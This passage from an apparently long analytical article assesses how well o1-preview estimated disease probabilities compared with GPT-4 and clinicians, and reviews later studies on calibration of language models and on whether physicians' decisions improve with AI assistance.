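The published evidence supports a ratio of 2.03 to 2.65, so o1-preview gave this result about the right weight. The table shows the same calculation for all eight results.

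| Result | Evidence | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 2.57 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Negative X-ray | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Positive mammogram | 13–33 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 19 |
| Negative mammogram | 0.05–0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Positive stress test | 2.03–2.65 | 2.3 | 86 | 21 |
| Negative stress test | 0.51–0.56 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| Positive urine culture | 9 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
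| Negative urine culture | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

These ratios are approximate. A ratio calculated from two medians can differ from the typical ratio of the individual answers. Morgan and colleagues also calculated a ratio for each clinician, so the two methods can be compared for the clinicians' results. Both give 21 for the positive stress test. For the positive mammogram, the medians give 19 and the individual answers 44, and for the positive urine culture they give 16 and 9. An error of a factor of two is therefore quite possible. Rounding adds uncertainty when the probabilities are tiny. o1-preview's ratio for a negative mammogram could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.6, depending on what the published 0.3% and 0.1% were before rounding.

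Even so, a ratio of 51 for a positive urine culture is too far from 9 to be an artifact of the method. The model reached 90% because its starting estimate of 15% and its ratio were both too high. If o1-preview had used the correct ratio of 9 with the same starting estimate, it would have reached 61%. If it had started at 1%, the top of the panel's range, and used its own ratio of 51, it would have reached 34%.

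With the positive X-ray, either error alone would have put o1-preview's estimate above the panel's final range, which stops at 65%. Starting at o1-preview's 70% and using the correct ratio of 2.57 gives 86%. Starting at 33.5%, the middle of the panel's range before the X-ray, and using o1-preview's ratio of 8 gives 80%.

o1-preview lowered the odds of disease too much after a negative X-ray, stress test or urine culture. Its starting estimates for these patients were also too high, so the two errors partly cancelled out. In the X-ray case, it started at 70%. A correct adjustment would have given 44%, but o1-preview went down to 28.5%, much closer to the panel's 10% to 19%. A small error after a negative test is therefore weak evidence that o1-preview adjusted correctly for the result.

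On five of the eight results, o1-preview's medians moved further than the evidence justifies. McCoy and colleagues found a similar fault in other models, which too often rated a new finding as strong evidence when an expert panel did not.

The table also suggests that o1-preview's lead over the clinicians on the X-ray and urine culture patients came mostly from lower starting estimates, at 70% instead of 80% and 15% instead of 20%. The clinicians' ratios after a positive result were closer to the evidence than the model's for both tests, though their high starting estimates may have made those ratios look better. The stress test was the only one where o1-preview clearly interpreted a positive result better than the clinicians did.

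### What the GPT-4 study had found

Rodman and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 21 October 2023, with a prompt designed to get specific numbers from it. They reported that its estimates had less error than the clinicians' before testing and after a negative result in every case. After a positive result, it was more accurate than the clinicians on the mammogram and the puzzle, about the same on the X-ray and the stress test, and worse on the urine culture. They wrote that they did not know why it was less accurate after positive results.

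Part of GPT-4's lead came from its consistency. Before the urine culture, its median of 26% was further from the truth than the clinicians' 20%, but its mean error was smaller, at 26 points compared with 32 for the clinicians. Half of GPT-4's answers were between 20% and 30%, while at least a quarter of the clinicians said 50% or more. Mean absolute error averages the size of every answer's error, so a group whose answers vary widely does badly even if its typical answer is fairly good. o1-preview's lead over the clinicians doesn't depend on this effect, because its medians were closer to the evidence than theirs on the same 11 estimates where its mean error was smaller.

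GPT-4 did best on the puzzle, which gives all the figures needed to solve it. Its median answers were the correct 2% and 0%, and its mean error after a positive result was 0.04 points, compared with 74.4 for the clinicians. Rodman and colleagues say that GPT-4 formally solved this problem, but that the spread of its answers about patients seemed to come from the randomness of its output.

GPT-4 could therefore do the calculation when it had the numbers, yet its estimate rose from 2.5% to 68.7% after a stress test result that should have less than tripled the odds. It may not have had a good figure for the test's accuracy, or may have had one and not used it. o1-preview writes out its working before it answers, which could explain why it did so much better on this question. The study didn't test that explanation, and o1-preview did almost exactly as badly as GPT-4 on the positive X-ray.

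Rodman and colleagues had used only one simple prompting method with GPT-4 and thought that others might give better results. A better prompt for GPT-4 might therefore remove some of the difference between the two models.

### From "no improvements" to "modestly outperforming"

The researchers' description of this result became more favorable over time. The December 2024 abstract of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* reported that "no improvements were observed with probabilistic reasoning". The June 2025 version still said o1-preview performed similarly to GPT-4. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues describe o1-preview as "modestly outperforming GPT-4 overall".

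The figures in the June 2025 table fit the later wording better. "No improvements" is hard to reconcile with a smaller mean error on 10 of 12 estimates, or with a drop from 68.7% to 10.9% on the stress test. "Modestly" is fair because much of the gain comes from that one question. But "overall" is a judgment about the whole table, and for this task the preprint's methods section lists the two measures of error but no test of whether the difference between the models was statistically significant.

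Press accounts were less careful about comparing the model with physicians. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, wrote that the model matched or outperformed physicians on all of the tasks, and wrongly described this task as estimating the chance of a change in future health. The claim about physicians is true of the average error across the 12 estimates, but not of the positive urine culture, where o1-preview did even worse than the clinicians, who also did badly.

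## How much can the probability result be trusted?

o1-preview's estimates were mostly closer to the evidence than the clinicians' were, but they concerned only four patients. The 100 runs that Brodeur and colleagues made of each case show how consistent the model is, not how it would do with a different patient. Nobody knows how consistent the clinicians were, because Morgan and colleagues did not assess the reliability of their survey.

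### Four patients

The table averages each group's three mean errors for each patient, in percentage points.

| Patient's suspected disease | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 28.0 | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.3 | 1.9 | 22.5 |
| Cardiac ischemia | 3.0 | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Urinary tract infection | 31.3 | 40.4 | 35.5 |

o1-preview had the smallest error for all four patients, which is the best that anyone could do in a test of this size. It still isn't much. If o1-preview and the clinicians were equally good, one side or the other would win all four about one time in eight.

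The size of the lead is also uncertain. If the four patients were a random sample of those whom primary care doctors send for tests, o1-preview's average lead of 15.5 points over the clinicians would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 29 points. Its 7-point lead over GPT-4 would have an interval of about −5 to 20, so this lead might disappear with other patients. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Morgan and colleagues picked the patients to represent four common testing decisions rather than at random.

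The choice of these four patients also favors low guesses. According to the panel, none of them is likely to have the disease before the test, and only the woman with the cough has a roughly even chance of having it after a positive result. Someone who answered 5% to all 12 questions without reading them would have a mean error of about 10 points, compared with 16 for o1-preview and 31 for the clinicians.

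o1-preview clearly wasn't doing this, since its median estimates ran from 0.1% to 94.9%. But the questions could expose a model that overestimates disease much more easily than one that underestimates it, and a model that was too reassuring would have done well. To catch that fault, the researchers would have needed patients who probably were ill, such as a man with crushing chest pain and an abnormal ECG. Rodman and colleagues acknowledged in the GPT-4 study that the cases were simplistic, which they considered the price of having clear reference answers.

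The clinicians' results are better supported than the model's, because family physicians in Istanbul overestimated disease in much the same way, including for three diseases that the American survey did not cover. There is no similar evidence to support o1-preview's results, although testing it on the Turkish scenarios would have been an easy way to get some.

### Could o1-preview have seen the answers?

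Morgan and colleagues' April 2021 article describes each patient and includes a table of the panel's answers. o1-preview's training data ended in October 2023, according to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, so it may have included the article. The model could also have learned the answers from press coverage. Healio, for example, printed the panel's probability ranges after positive and negative test results for all four diseases.

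The researchers checked for memorization only in the NEJM case conferences. There, o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before the training cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it (P = 0.59). These percentages imply 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones. With so few later cases, the results are compatible with no advantage on the earlier ones or with an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.

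The same check was impossible for the probability questions because they were all published before the cutoff. The researchers could instead have changed details in the questions, such as making the 45-year-old woman 65 or replacing the stress test with a more accurate one. A model that could work through the problem should then have changed its estimates by about the right amount, while one that had memorized the article would probably have stayed close to the original answers.

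The best evidence against memorization is that o1-preview did badly on two of the four patients. The table that gives the right range for the positive stress test also gives the ranges for the chest X-ray and the urine culture. If o1-preview had been recalling the table, it should have got those right too.

Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model can remember one figure from an article and forget another, and this article prints the practitioners' wrong answers beside the panel's right ones, so a partial memory of it could mislead the model as easily as help it. Partial recall could therefore still explain the model's good results on the mammogram and the stress test. Its stress test answers were fairly spread out, though, which looks more like estimating than repeating a published range.

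Some exposure would be legitimate. The task requires knowing roughly how common breast cancer is at 45 and how often mammograms are wrong, and a model can only learn that from what people have written. Exposure would be a problem if the model had learned the answers to these particular questions, because it would then do worse on patients whose cases nobody had written up.

### Are the reference answers right?

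The panel's answer for the man with foul-smelling urine depends on not counting asymptomatic bacteriuria as an infection. Morgan and colleagues suggest that practitioners' initial estimates may have been too high because asymptomatic bacteriuria has come to be defined as a separate condition. They cite a 2019 guideline update, and they were still collecting answers that year.

If bacteria without symptoms counted as an infection, a positive culture would be nearly enough to diagnose one. o1-preview's 90% would then be about right, and the clinicians' median of 80% a little low. Under the panel's definition, which is now standard, both estimates are far too high. A clinician might also count the smell as a symptom.

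The pneumonia case casts more doubt on the panel's estimates. Despite the patient's fever, cough and faint breath sounds, the panel put her chance of pneumonia at only 25% to 42% before the X-ray, while clinicians and both models put it at 70% to 80%. The models' agreement with the clinicians is weak evidence against the panel, since the models learned partly from what clinicians write. Morgan and colleagues think the clinicians may have overestimated infections because doctors often prescribe antibiotics, appropriately, when an infection is only moderately likely. Doctors used to treating such patients for pneumonia may come to think that most of them have it.

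On the other hand, a written case leaves out a lot. In one survey, British and Australian doctors estimated the chances of angina, a blood clot in the leg and a future stroke, and the researchers took the correct answers from statistical decision rules. *Estimating disease likelihood*, a 2004 comment on the survey in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, discusses whether the doctors had enough information, given that they couldn't examine the patients, and how accurate the rules were as a standard. Both questions apply to the woman with the cough. A doctor can't tell from five lines of text how ill she looks, and may picture someone sicker than the average patient in the studies the panel used. The Turkish researchers' reference answer for their own pneumonia patient, 5% before the X-ray, suggests that such figures also depend a good deal on the scenario and on who chooses the studies.

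o1-preview's lead over the clinicians on this patient would almost disappear if the panel was wrong and the true chance before the X-ray was 70%. Using the panel's likelihood ratios, the correct answers would then be 86% after a positive X-ray and 44% after a negative one. o1-preview's median estimates would be off by 0 points before the X-ray, 9 after a positive result and 15 after a negative one, while the clinicians' would be off by 10, 9 and 6.

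Leaving out the disputed patients has the opposite effect on the overall result:

| Patients included | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 15.9 | 23.1 | 31.4 |
| Without the urine case | 10.8 | 17.4 | 30.0 |
| Breast cancer and ischemia only | 2.2 | 11.3 | 24.0 |

Disputes over the reference answers don't explain o1-preview's lead, because the lead is largest where the answers are least controversial. Without the disputed cases, though, the evidence for the lead comes from two patients, both women in their forties with a very low chance of disease.

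In 2021, Arjun Manrai, later a senior author of the o1 study, wrote an invited commentary on the survey, "Physicians, Probabilities, and Populations". Healio quotes him as writing that the survey points "to new targets for medical education". He seems to have thought that the clinicians, not the panel, needed correcting. That view is reasonable for the mammogram and the stress test, where the typical answers after a positive result were more than five times the top of the panel's range, but it is less obviously right for the chest X-ray.

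### Does everyone overestimate rare diseases?

In the online letter to *Science*, allenlimd writes that all groups overestimated the likelihood of low-prevalence conditions. This is one of three examples in the letter where the AI had little or no advantage, along with the cannot-miss diagnoses and the six diagnostic vignettes.

The remark is true of the clinicians. Three of the four diseases (breast cancer, ischemia and urinary infection) were rare in patients like these, and all nine of the clinicians' median estimates for them were above the panel's ranges. The remark is mostly true of GPT-4, which had seven medians above the ranges and two within them. For o1-preview, five were above, three were within and one was below. Its median for breast cancer was 0.3% before the mammogram, within the panel's range of 0.2% to 0.3%, and slightly too low after a positive mammogram. However, at least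 a quarter of its individual answers before the mammogram were overestimates of 0.5% or higher.

Even if the remark were true of all three groups, it wouldn't show that the advantage was small. Two people can both overestimate a 6% chance, one by saying 8% and the other by saying 50%.

The letter's objection to historical comparisons is also weaker here than for the written reasoning, because the distance between an estimate and a fixed reference answer doesn't depend on who measures it. The Turkish survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, gives no sign that clinicians had become better at estimating probabilities since the earlier survey ended in 2019, though the pandemic might have helped by making them think about false positives.

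### What it would take to measure calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen as often as the forecasts imply. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% chance of heart disease and another 100 a 60% chance. If doctors later find the disease in 10 people in the first group and 60 in the second, the model is well calibrated. If they find it in 10 and 30, the model's 10% estimates are well calibrated, but its 60% estimates are twice as high as they should be.

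One patient's outcome can't show whether a probability estimate is accurate. Someone with a 60% chance of heart disease either has it or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with the estimate. If ten patients each have a 10% chance of a disease, there is about a 35% chance that none of them has it. If they each have a 20% chance, there is still about an 11% chance that none does, so finding no disease in ten patients hardly distinguishes the two estimates. With 1,000 patients, the expected numbers of cases are 100 and 200, which are easy to tell apart. Rare diseases require even larger groups, since 10,000 women with a 0.3% chance of breast cancer would include only about 30 cases.

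The reference ranges get around this problem because other researchers have already counted the cases in large groups. If o1-preview gives an estimate of 0.3% for a woman like those in the studies, that agrees with what happened to them. But this checks the model on only four types of patient, each described in a few lines, and the check is valid only if the panel chose the right studies.

### Tests on real records

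*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at a large American medical center. Physicians had reviewed the charts and determined that 43% of the patients had sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, how likely each disease was. They used the same form of question as Rodman and colleagues had used with GPT-4.

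The stated probabilities were little better than guesses at separating sick patients from healthy ones. Their area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than one without it, averaged 50.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's estimates for heart failure differed from the true rate by 77 percentage points on average. Because only 11% of the patients had heart failure, nearly all of that must be overestimation. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the gap fell to 1 point. An estimate that changes this much when one detail is added probably had little to do with the patient. A conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of records was off by 10 points for heart failure and 2 for irregular heartbeat.

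These models were older and weaker than o1-preview, and they worked from a list of numbers, without the patient's complaint or history. The study is therefore poor evidence about o1-preview, but it does show that a model can state a precise probability without any basis.

OpenAI's models have also done worse than conventional models at clinical prediction. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) compared GPT models with statistical models trained on local data, using patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV, a hospital research database. The locally trained models were better at separating patients who had the predicted outcome from those who did not, even when GPT's prompt included examples.

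The results for newer models are better but still mixed. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, May 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Thinking on the records of patients who had bled into the space around the brain from a burst aneurysm. The model estimated the chance that part of the brain would later run short of blood, a complication that typically develops 3 to 14 days after the bleed. Two intensive care specialists made the same predictions from the same data. Of the 201 patients in the main analysis, 60 had the complication.

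GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.70 to 0.75, depending on how many days of data it had, and the specialists' was 0.71 to 0.76. GPT-5.5's Brier score was 0.183 to 0.189. This score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the complication occurred, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. Estimating 30% for every patient, the proportion who had the complication, would have scored 0.21, so GPT-5.5's estimates were only modestly informative. They were also slightly too extreme, with calibration slopes of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is ideal.

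Two other results from Ay and colleagues' study are relevant to o1-preview's 100 runs. When they repeated the questions for 20 of the patients, GPT-5.5 gave almost the same answers each time. Yet about 25% of the predictions it made with high confidence (75% or more) were wrong. They found that the model's confidence was not a reliable guide to whether it was right, although the error rate alone isn't shocking, since predictions made with 75% confidence should be wrong a quarter of the time. Readers could not have detected the errors from the consistency of the model's answers.

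Predicting a complication is a different task from estimating whether a patient has a disease now. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026) also tested prediction of a later outcome, and its GPT models identified the patients who would do badly after a brain hemorrhage about as well as an established clinical score did. *Large language model detects previously undiagnosed heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (2026) is closer to the o1 task. In that study, MedGuide-14B, a fairly small model tuned for medicine, estimated the chance that patients with fatty liver disease already had this type of heart failure, which doctors often miss. When the researchers sorted the patients into ten groups by estimated risk, the estimates closely matched the share of each group who had it.

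Researchers can also correct a badly calibrated model afterward. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (2026), which covered sepsis, stomach cancer and leukemia, the language models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. The researchers then used patients with known outcomes to adjust these probabilities to match how often the disease actually occurred. After this correction, the Brier scores were about as good as those of the best conventional models. However, one of the correction methods made the estimates so similar to each other that, for two of the diseases, they were less useful for decisions than the uncorrected ones.

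Good calibration therefore seems possible for language models, but it depends on the model, the disease and whether anyone has corrected the estimates using real outcomes. None of these studies tested o1-preview, and its results on four written cases can't substitute for such a study.

### How much should a new finding count?

Calibration concerns the final probability. McCoy and colleagues gave ten models script concordance tests, which check an earlier step, judging how far a new finding should move an estimate. According to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the questions cover management as well as diagnosis and come from ten international sets, nine of them newly released. The benchmark is therefore far broader than a survey about four patients, and using newly released sets lowers the risk that a model had already seen the answers.

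The usual scoring gives an answer more credit the more experts chose it. Suppose ten experts rate what a positive stress test means for the 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, on a scale from −2 to +2. Six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 gets full credit, +2 gets half and 0 gets a sixth. Partial credit allows for disagreement between experts, which a single correct answer would not.

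The models McCoy and colleagues tested tended to overreact to new findings, and o1-preview overreacted to five of the eight results in the probability task. Eight results are too few to tell whether this was typical of o1-preview.

The script concordance test has its own weakness, because it scores answers against expert opinion. Clinicians in the survey gave a positive stress test far too much weight. If the experts on a panel made the same mistake, most of them would choose +2, and a model that correctly chose +1 would lose points. The reference ranges in the probability task avoid this problem because they come from published studies of how often each test is right.

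## Would such notes and estimates lead to better decisions?

A more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. A doctor who would prescribe an antibiotic at a 50% chance of pneumonia would also prescribe it at 95%, so the patient gets the same pills either way. An error affects the patient when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

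### The treatment threshold

Treatment can help people who have the disease, but it can only harm people who don't. On average, it is worthwhile if

probability × benefit > (1 − probability) × harm

which is the same as

probability > harm / (harm + benefit)

The figure on the right is the treatment threshold. Suppose an antibiotic prevents four days of illness in an infected patient, after allowing for side effects, and makes an uninfected patient feel unwell for one day. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If 100 patients each have a 20% chance of infection, treating them all prevents 20 × 4 = 80 days of illness and causes 80 × 1 = 80 days of feeling unwell, so it makes no difference overall. If they each have an 8% chance, treatment prevents 32 days and causes 92. At 90%, it prevents 360 days and causes 10.

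Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, state the same rule in odds. A doctor should act when the odds of disease are higher than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. In the antibiotic example, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, which is the same as a probability of 20%. Two doctors who agree on the probability can still reasonably disagree about treatment, because they may weigh these harms differently.

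### What the surveyed practitioners would have done

Morgan and colleagues also asked about treatment, and 393 of the 553 practitioners (71.1%) would have given antibiotics to the man with foul-smelling urine after a positive urine culture. The panel, however, put his chance of infection at 8.3% at most, well below the 20% threshold in the example. o1-preview's estimate of 90% would have supported their decision, and it might have led some of the others to prescribe too.

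Whether bacteria without symptoms count as an infection matters less for this decision than for the estimate. If they do count, the 90% estimate is about right, but an antibiotic would do little for a man who feels well. If it saves him a tenth of a day and the harm is still one day, the threshold for treating him rises to 91%.

After the 43-year-old woman's positive stress test, 432 practitioners (78.1%) would have treated her for cardiac ischemia. o1-preview's estimate of 10.9% is a reason for restraint, but how strong a reason depends on the treatment, which could range from a daily pill to a procedure to open an artery. A cheap, safe drug might be worthwhile at a probability of 5%, while a risky procedure might be worthwhile only at a much higher one. A doctor who accepted the 10.9% could also order a more accurate test before deciding.

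The largest errors might have done no harm to the woman with suspected pneumonia. After a positive X-ray, the practitioners and o1-preview both greatly overestimated her chance of pneumonia, and 551 of the 553 practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics. That decision was still right, because the panel's range of 46% to 65% is also far above 20%.

After a negative X-ray, 401 practitioners (72.5%) would still have prescribed, so at least 399 would have given antibiotics whatever the X-ray showed. The panel's range was now 10% to 19%, just under the example's 20% threshold. o1-preview's estimate of 28.5% was much closer to that range than the clinicians' 50%, but both were above the threshold and would have led to the same unnecessary prescription. With a threshold of 30%, o1-preview's estimate would have led to the right decision and the clinicians' to the wrong one. We therefore can't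 tell from o1-preview's smaller average error how many decisions it would improve.

### Physicians with access to a model

These comparisons assume that a doctor would act on the model's estimate, and trials of other models suggest that doctors often don't. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. They had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same six on which Brodeur and colleagues later tested o1-preview. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

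Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so the physicians with GPT-4 would have done better, on average, by copying its answers. Its estimated lead over the physicians without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

The physicians may not have known how to get those answers. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians could use the chatbot as they liked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists other possible reasons that the trial didn't test, including that physicians stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. It also points out that the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

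GPT-4 helped more with management decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case in the trial of 92 physicians that supplied the answers to the "Grey Matters" cases.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by changing how physicians used the model. They customized GPT-4 to form its own view of a case, compare it with the physician's and write up where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy physicians worked on the same six vignettes. Those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, while those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting it and 82% afterward.

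The model alone scored 87% in the paper's results (90% in its abstract), which was not significantly different from either group's score. The new procedure let physicians nearly catch up with the model, but there is no sign that physicians and the model together did better than the model alone. The model's opinion was also less independent than the researchers had intended, which made it less valuable as a second opinion. They had told it to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers but, judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so.

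### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues looked more closely at what goes wrong when experts receive a probability from a machine. Their AI, an image-reading program rather than a language model, estimated the probability of various abnormalities on a chest X-ray. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read X-rays from past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists reported their own probabilities and said whether they would treat or follow up. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

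The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but on average this didn't make them more accurate. They improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The clinical history did help, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

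To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds formula with two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

If a radiologist combined the evidence perfectly, b and d would both be 1, provided that the AI's likelihood ratio included only what its prediction added to the radiologist's own information. The radiologists actually gave the AI's prediction a weight of about 0.26 and their own information about 0.88. If the AI's prediction alone should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10, the radiologists multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

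Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its information, but that can't explain why radiologists sometimes got worse. In the model that fitted best, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist has already raised the estimate because of a faint shadow, and the AI gives a high probability because of the same shadow, raising the estimate again counts the shadow twice.

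Language models could cause a similar problem for a different reason. In the urine case, o1-preview and the clinicians made nearly the same mistake, possibly because the model had learned from what clinicians write. A doctor who took the model's 90% as independent confirmation would become more confident in a wrong answer. The model's estimate was much better in the stress test case, but a doctor who started at 70% and gave that estimate little weight might still decide to treat.

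Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to leave a case entirely to either the AI or a radiologist, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. That conclusion may not apply in a primary care clinic, where someone has to collect much of the relevant information by talking to the patient.

### Does a written argument help?

A doctor can check a written argument against the patient's findings, which a bare probability doesn't allow. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether such explanations improve diagnostic accuracy. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no help. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation,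 a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. The single diagnosis and the ranked list made no significant difference. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. With a wrong step-by-step argument, they did so in 30% of cases.

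o1-preview's responses contained both a ranked list and an explanation. The experiment suggests that the explanation would be the more useful part to a colleague. The evidence for this is not very strong, though. GPT-4 was itself right more often when it wrote out the steps, in 80% of cases compared with 65% for the top of its list. One analysis that adjusted for this still favored the steps, but another found no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. The figures on wrong advice also come from only seven cases for the list and four for the argument.

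A convincing argument can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians a system that answered questions and cited medical sources. It was built on Llama 4 Scout, a model newer than o1. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the system's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

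Most of the harmful changes happened when a source seemed to support the system's mistake. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 23 times out of 25 if none of the system's sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 if at least one did. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the changes, because a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it.

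The same could happen with a note that earns full marks on R-IDEA. In the invented case of the torn aorta, the second doctor's mistaken note ranked a heart attack first and supported it with two real findings. A tired colleague might find that harder to reject than a note that said only "heart attack".

### Better notes in real clinics

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking notes reflect better care. At two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician examined and treated the same patient without seeing either version of the plan, then compared the two versions without knowing which one the model had influenced.

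The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions in 54% of the notes and their diagnoses in 41%. Academic physicians who only read the records rated the revised plans higher, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anemia and urinary tract infection. They didn't detect significantly more disease.

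Abaluck and colleagues explain that someone reviewing a record can judge whether it is consistent, but can't know what the health worker missed or left out. The physicians who graded o1-preview didn't have this problem, because each teaching case contains all the information there is about its patient. In a real clinic, a high R-IDEA score would have the same weakness as the academic reviewers' ratings, because the grader couldn't know what was missing from the record.

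The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plans closer to the physician's, so their review did little to filter out bad suggestions. Health workers with a three-year diploma may find it harder than physicians would to judge such advice.

A much larger trial in Kenya, which enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025, measured what happened to them. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use electronic records with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

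Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records and rated those from the AI group higher. The odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher, with similar increases for the completeness of the note and the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI may therefore have a modest benefit, which would be hard to detect because so few patients in either group had a treatment failure.

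An earlier study at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had more promising results, with clinicians who used the assistant making 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, reviewers judged those errors from the records. The later trial also found better records, but no clear effect on patients.

In some settings, AI may not change physicians' notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a physician. A classification program could barely distinguish the physicians' notes on these patients from their notes on other patients. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it also means that the chatbot had no detectable effect on the diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes.

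These trials took place in outpatient care, where most patients are less ill than those on a hospital ward. In hospitals, the software that rates two parts of R-IDEA in residents' notes could provide feedback that supervisors don't have time to give. The Nigerian results are a reason to test whether residents who improved their scores would also make better decisions.

### What should researchers test next?

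Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time their doctors start using a model. According to Narang, they want these trials in real care settings, and want health systems to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy. Rodman told Narang that the study's results don't mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care."

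Clinicians are already using AI without waiting for the trials. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, an AI-based reference service, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. AI's effect on treatment decisions may therefore matter more in practice than its ability to diagnose.

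Rodman thinks the most obvious use for the technology is to catch errors before they happen. A model would look for signs that a doctor was making a mistake and raise an alarm or offer a second opinion. The Kenyan assistant worked similarly, showing a red alert when it classified the clinician's entry as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72%. Such an alarm would help patients only if clinicians acted on it much more often when it was right, without also following it when it was wrong.
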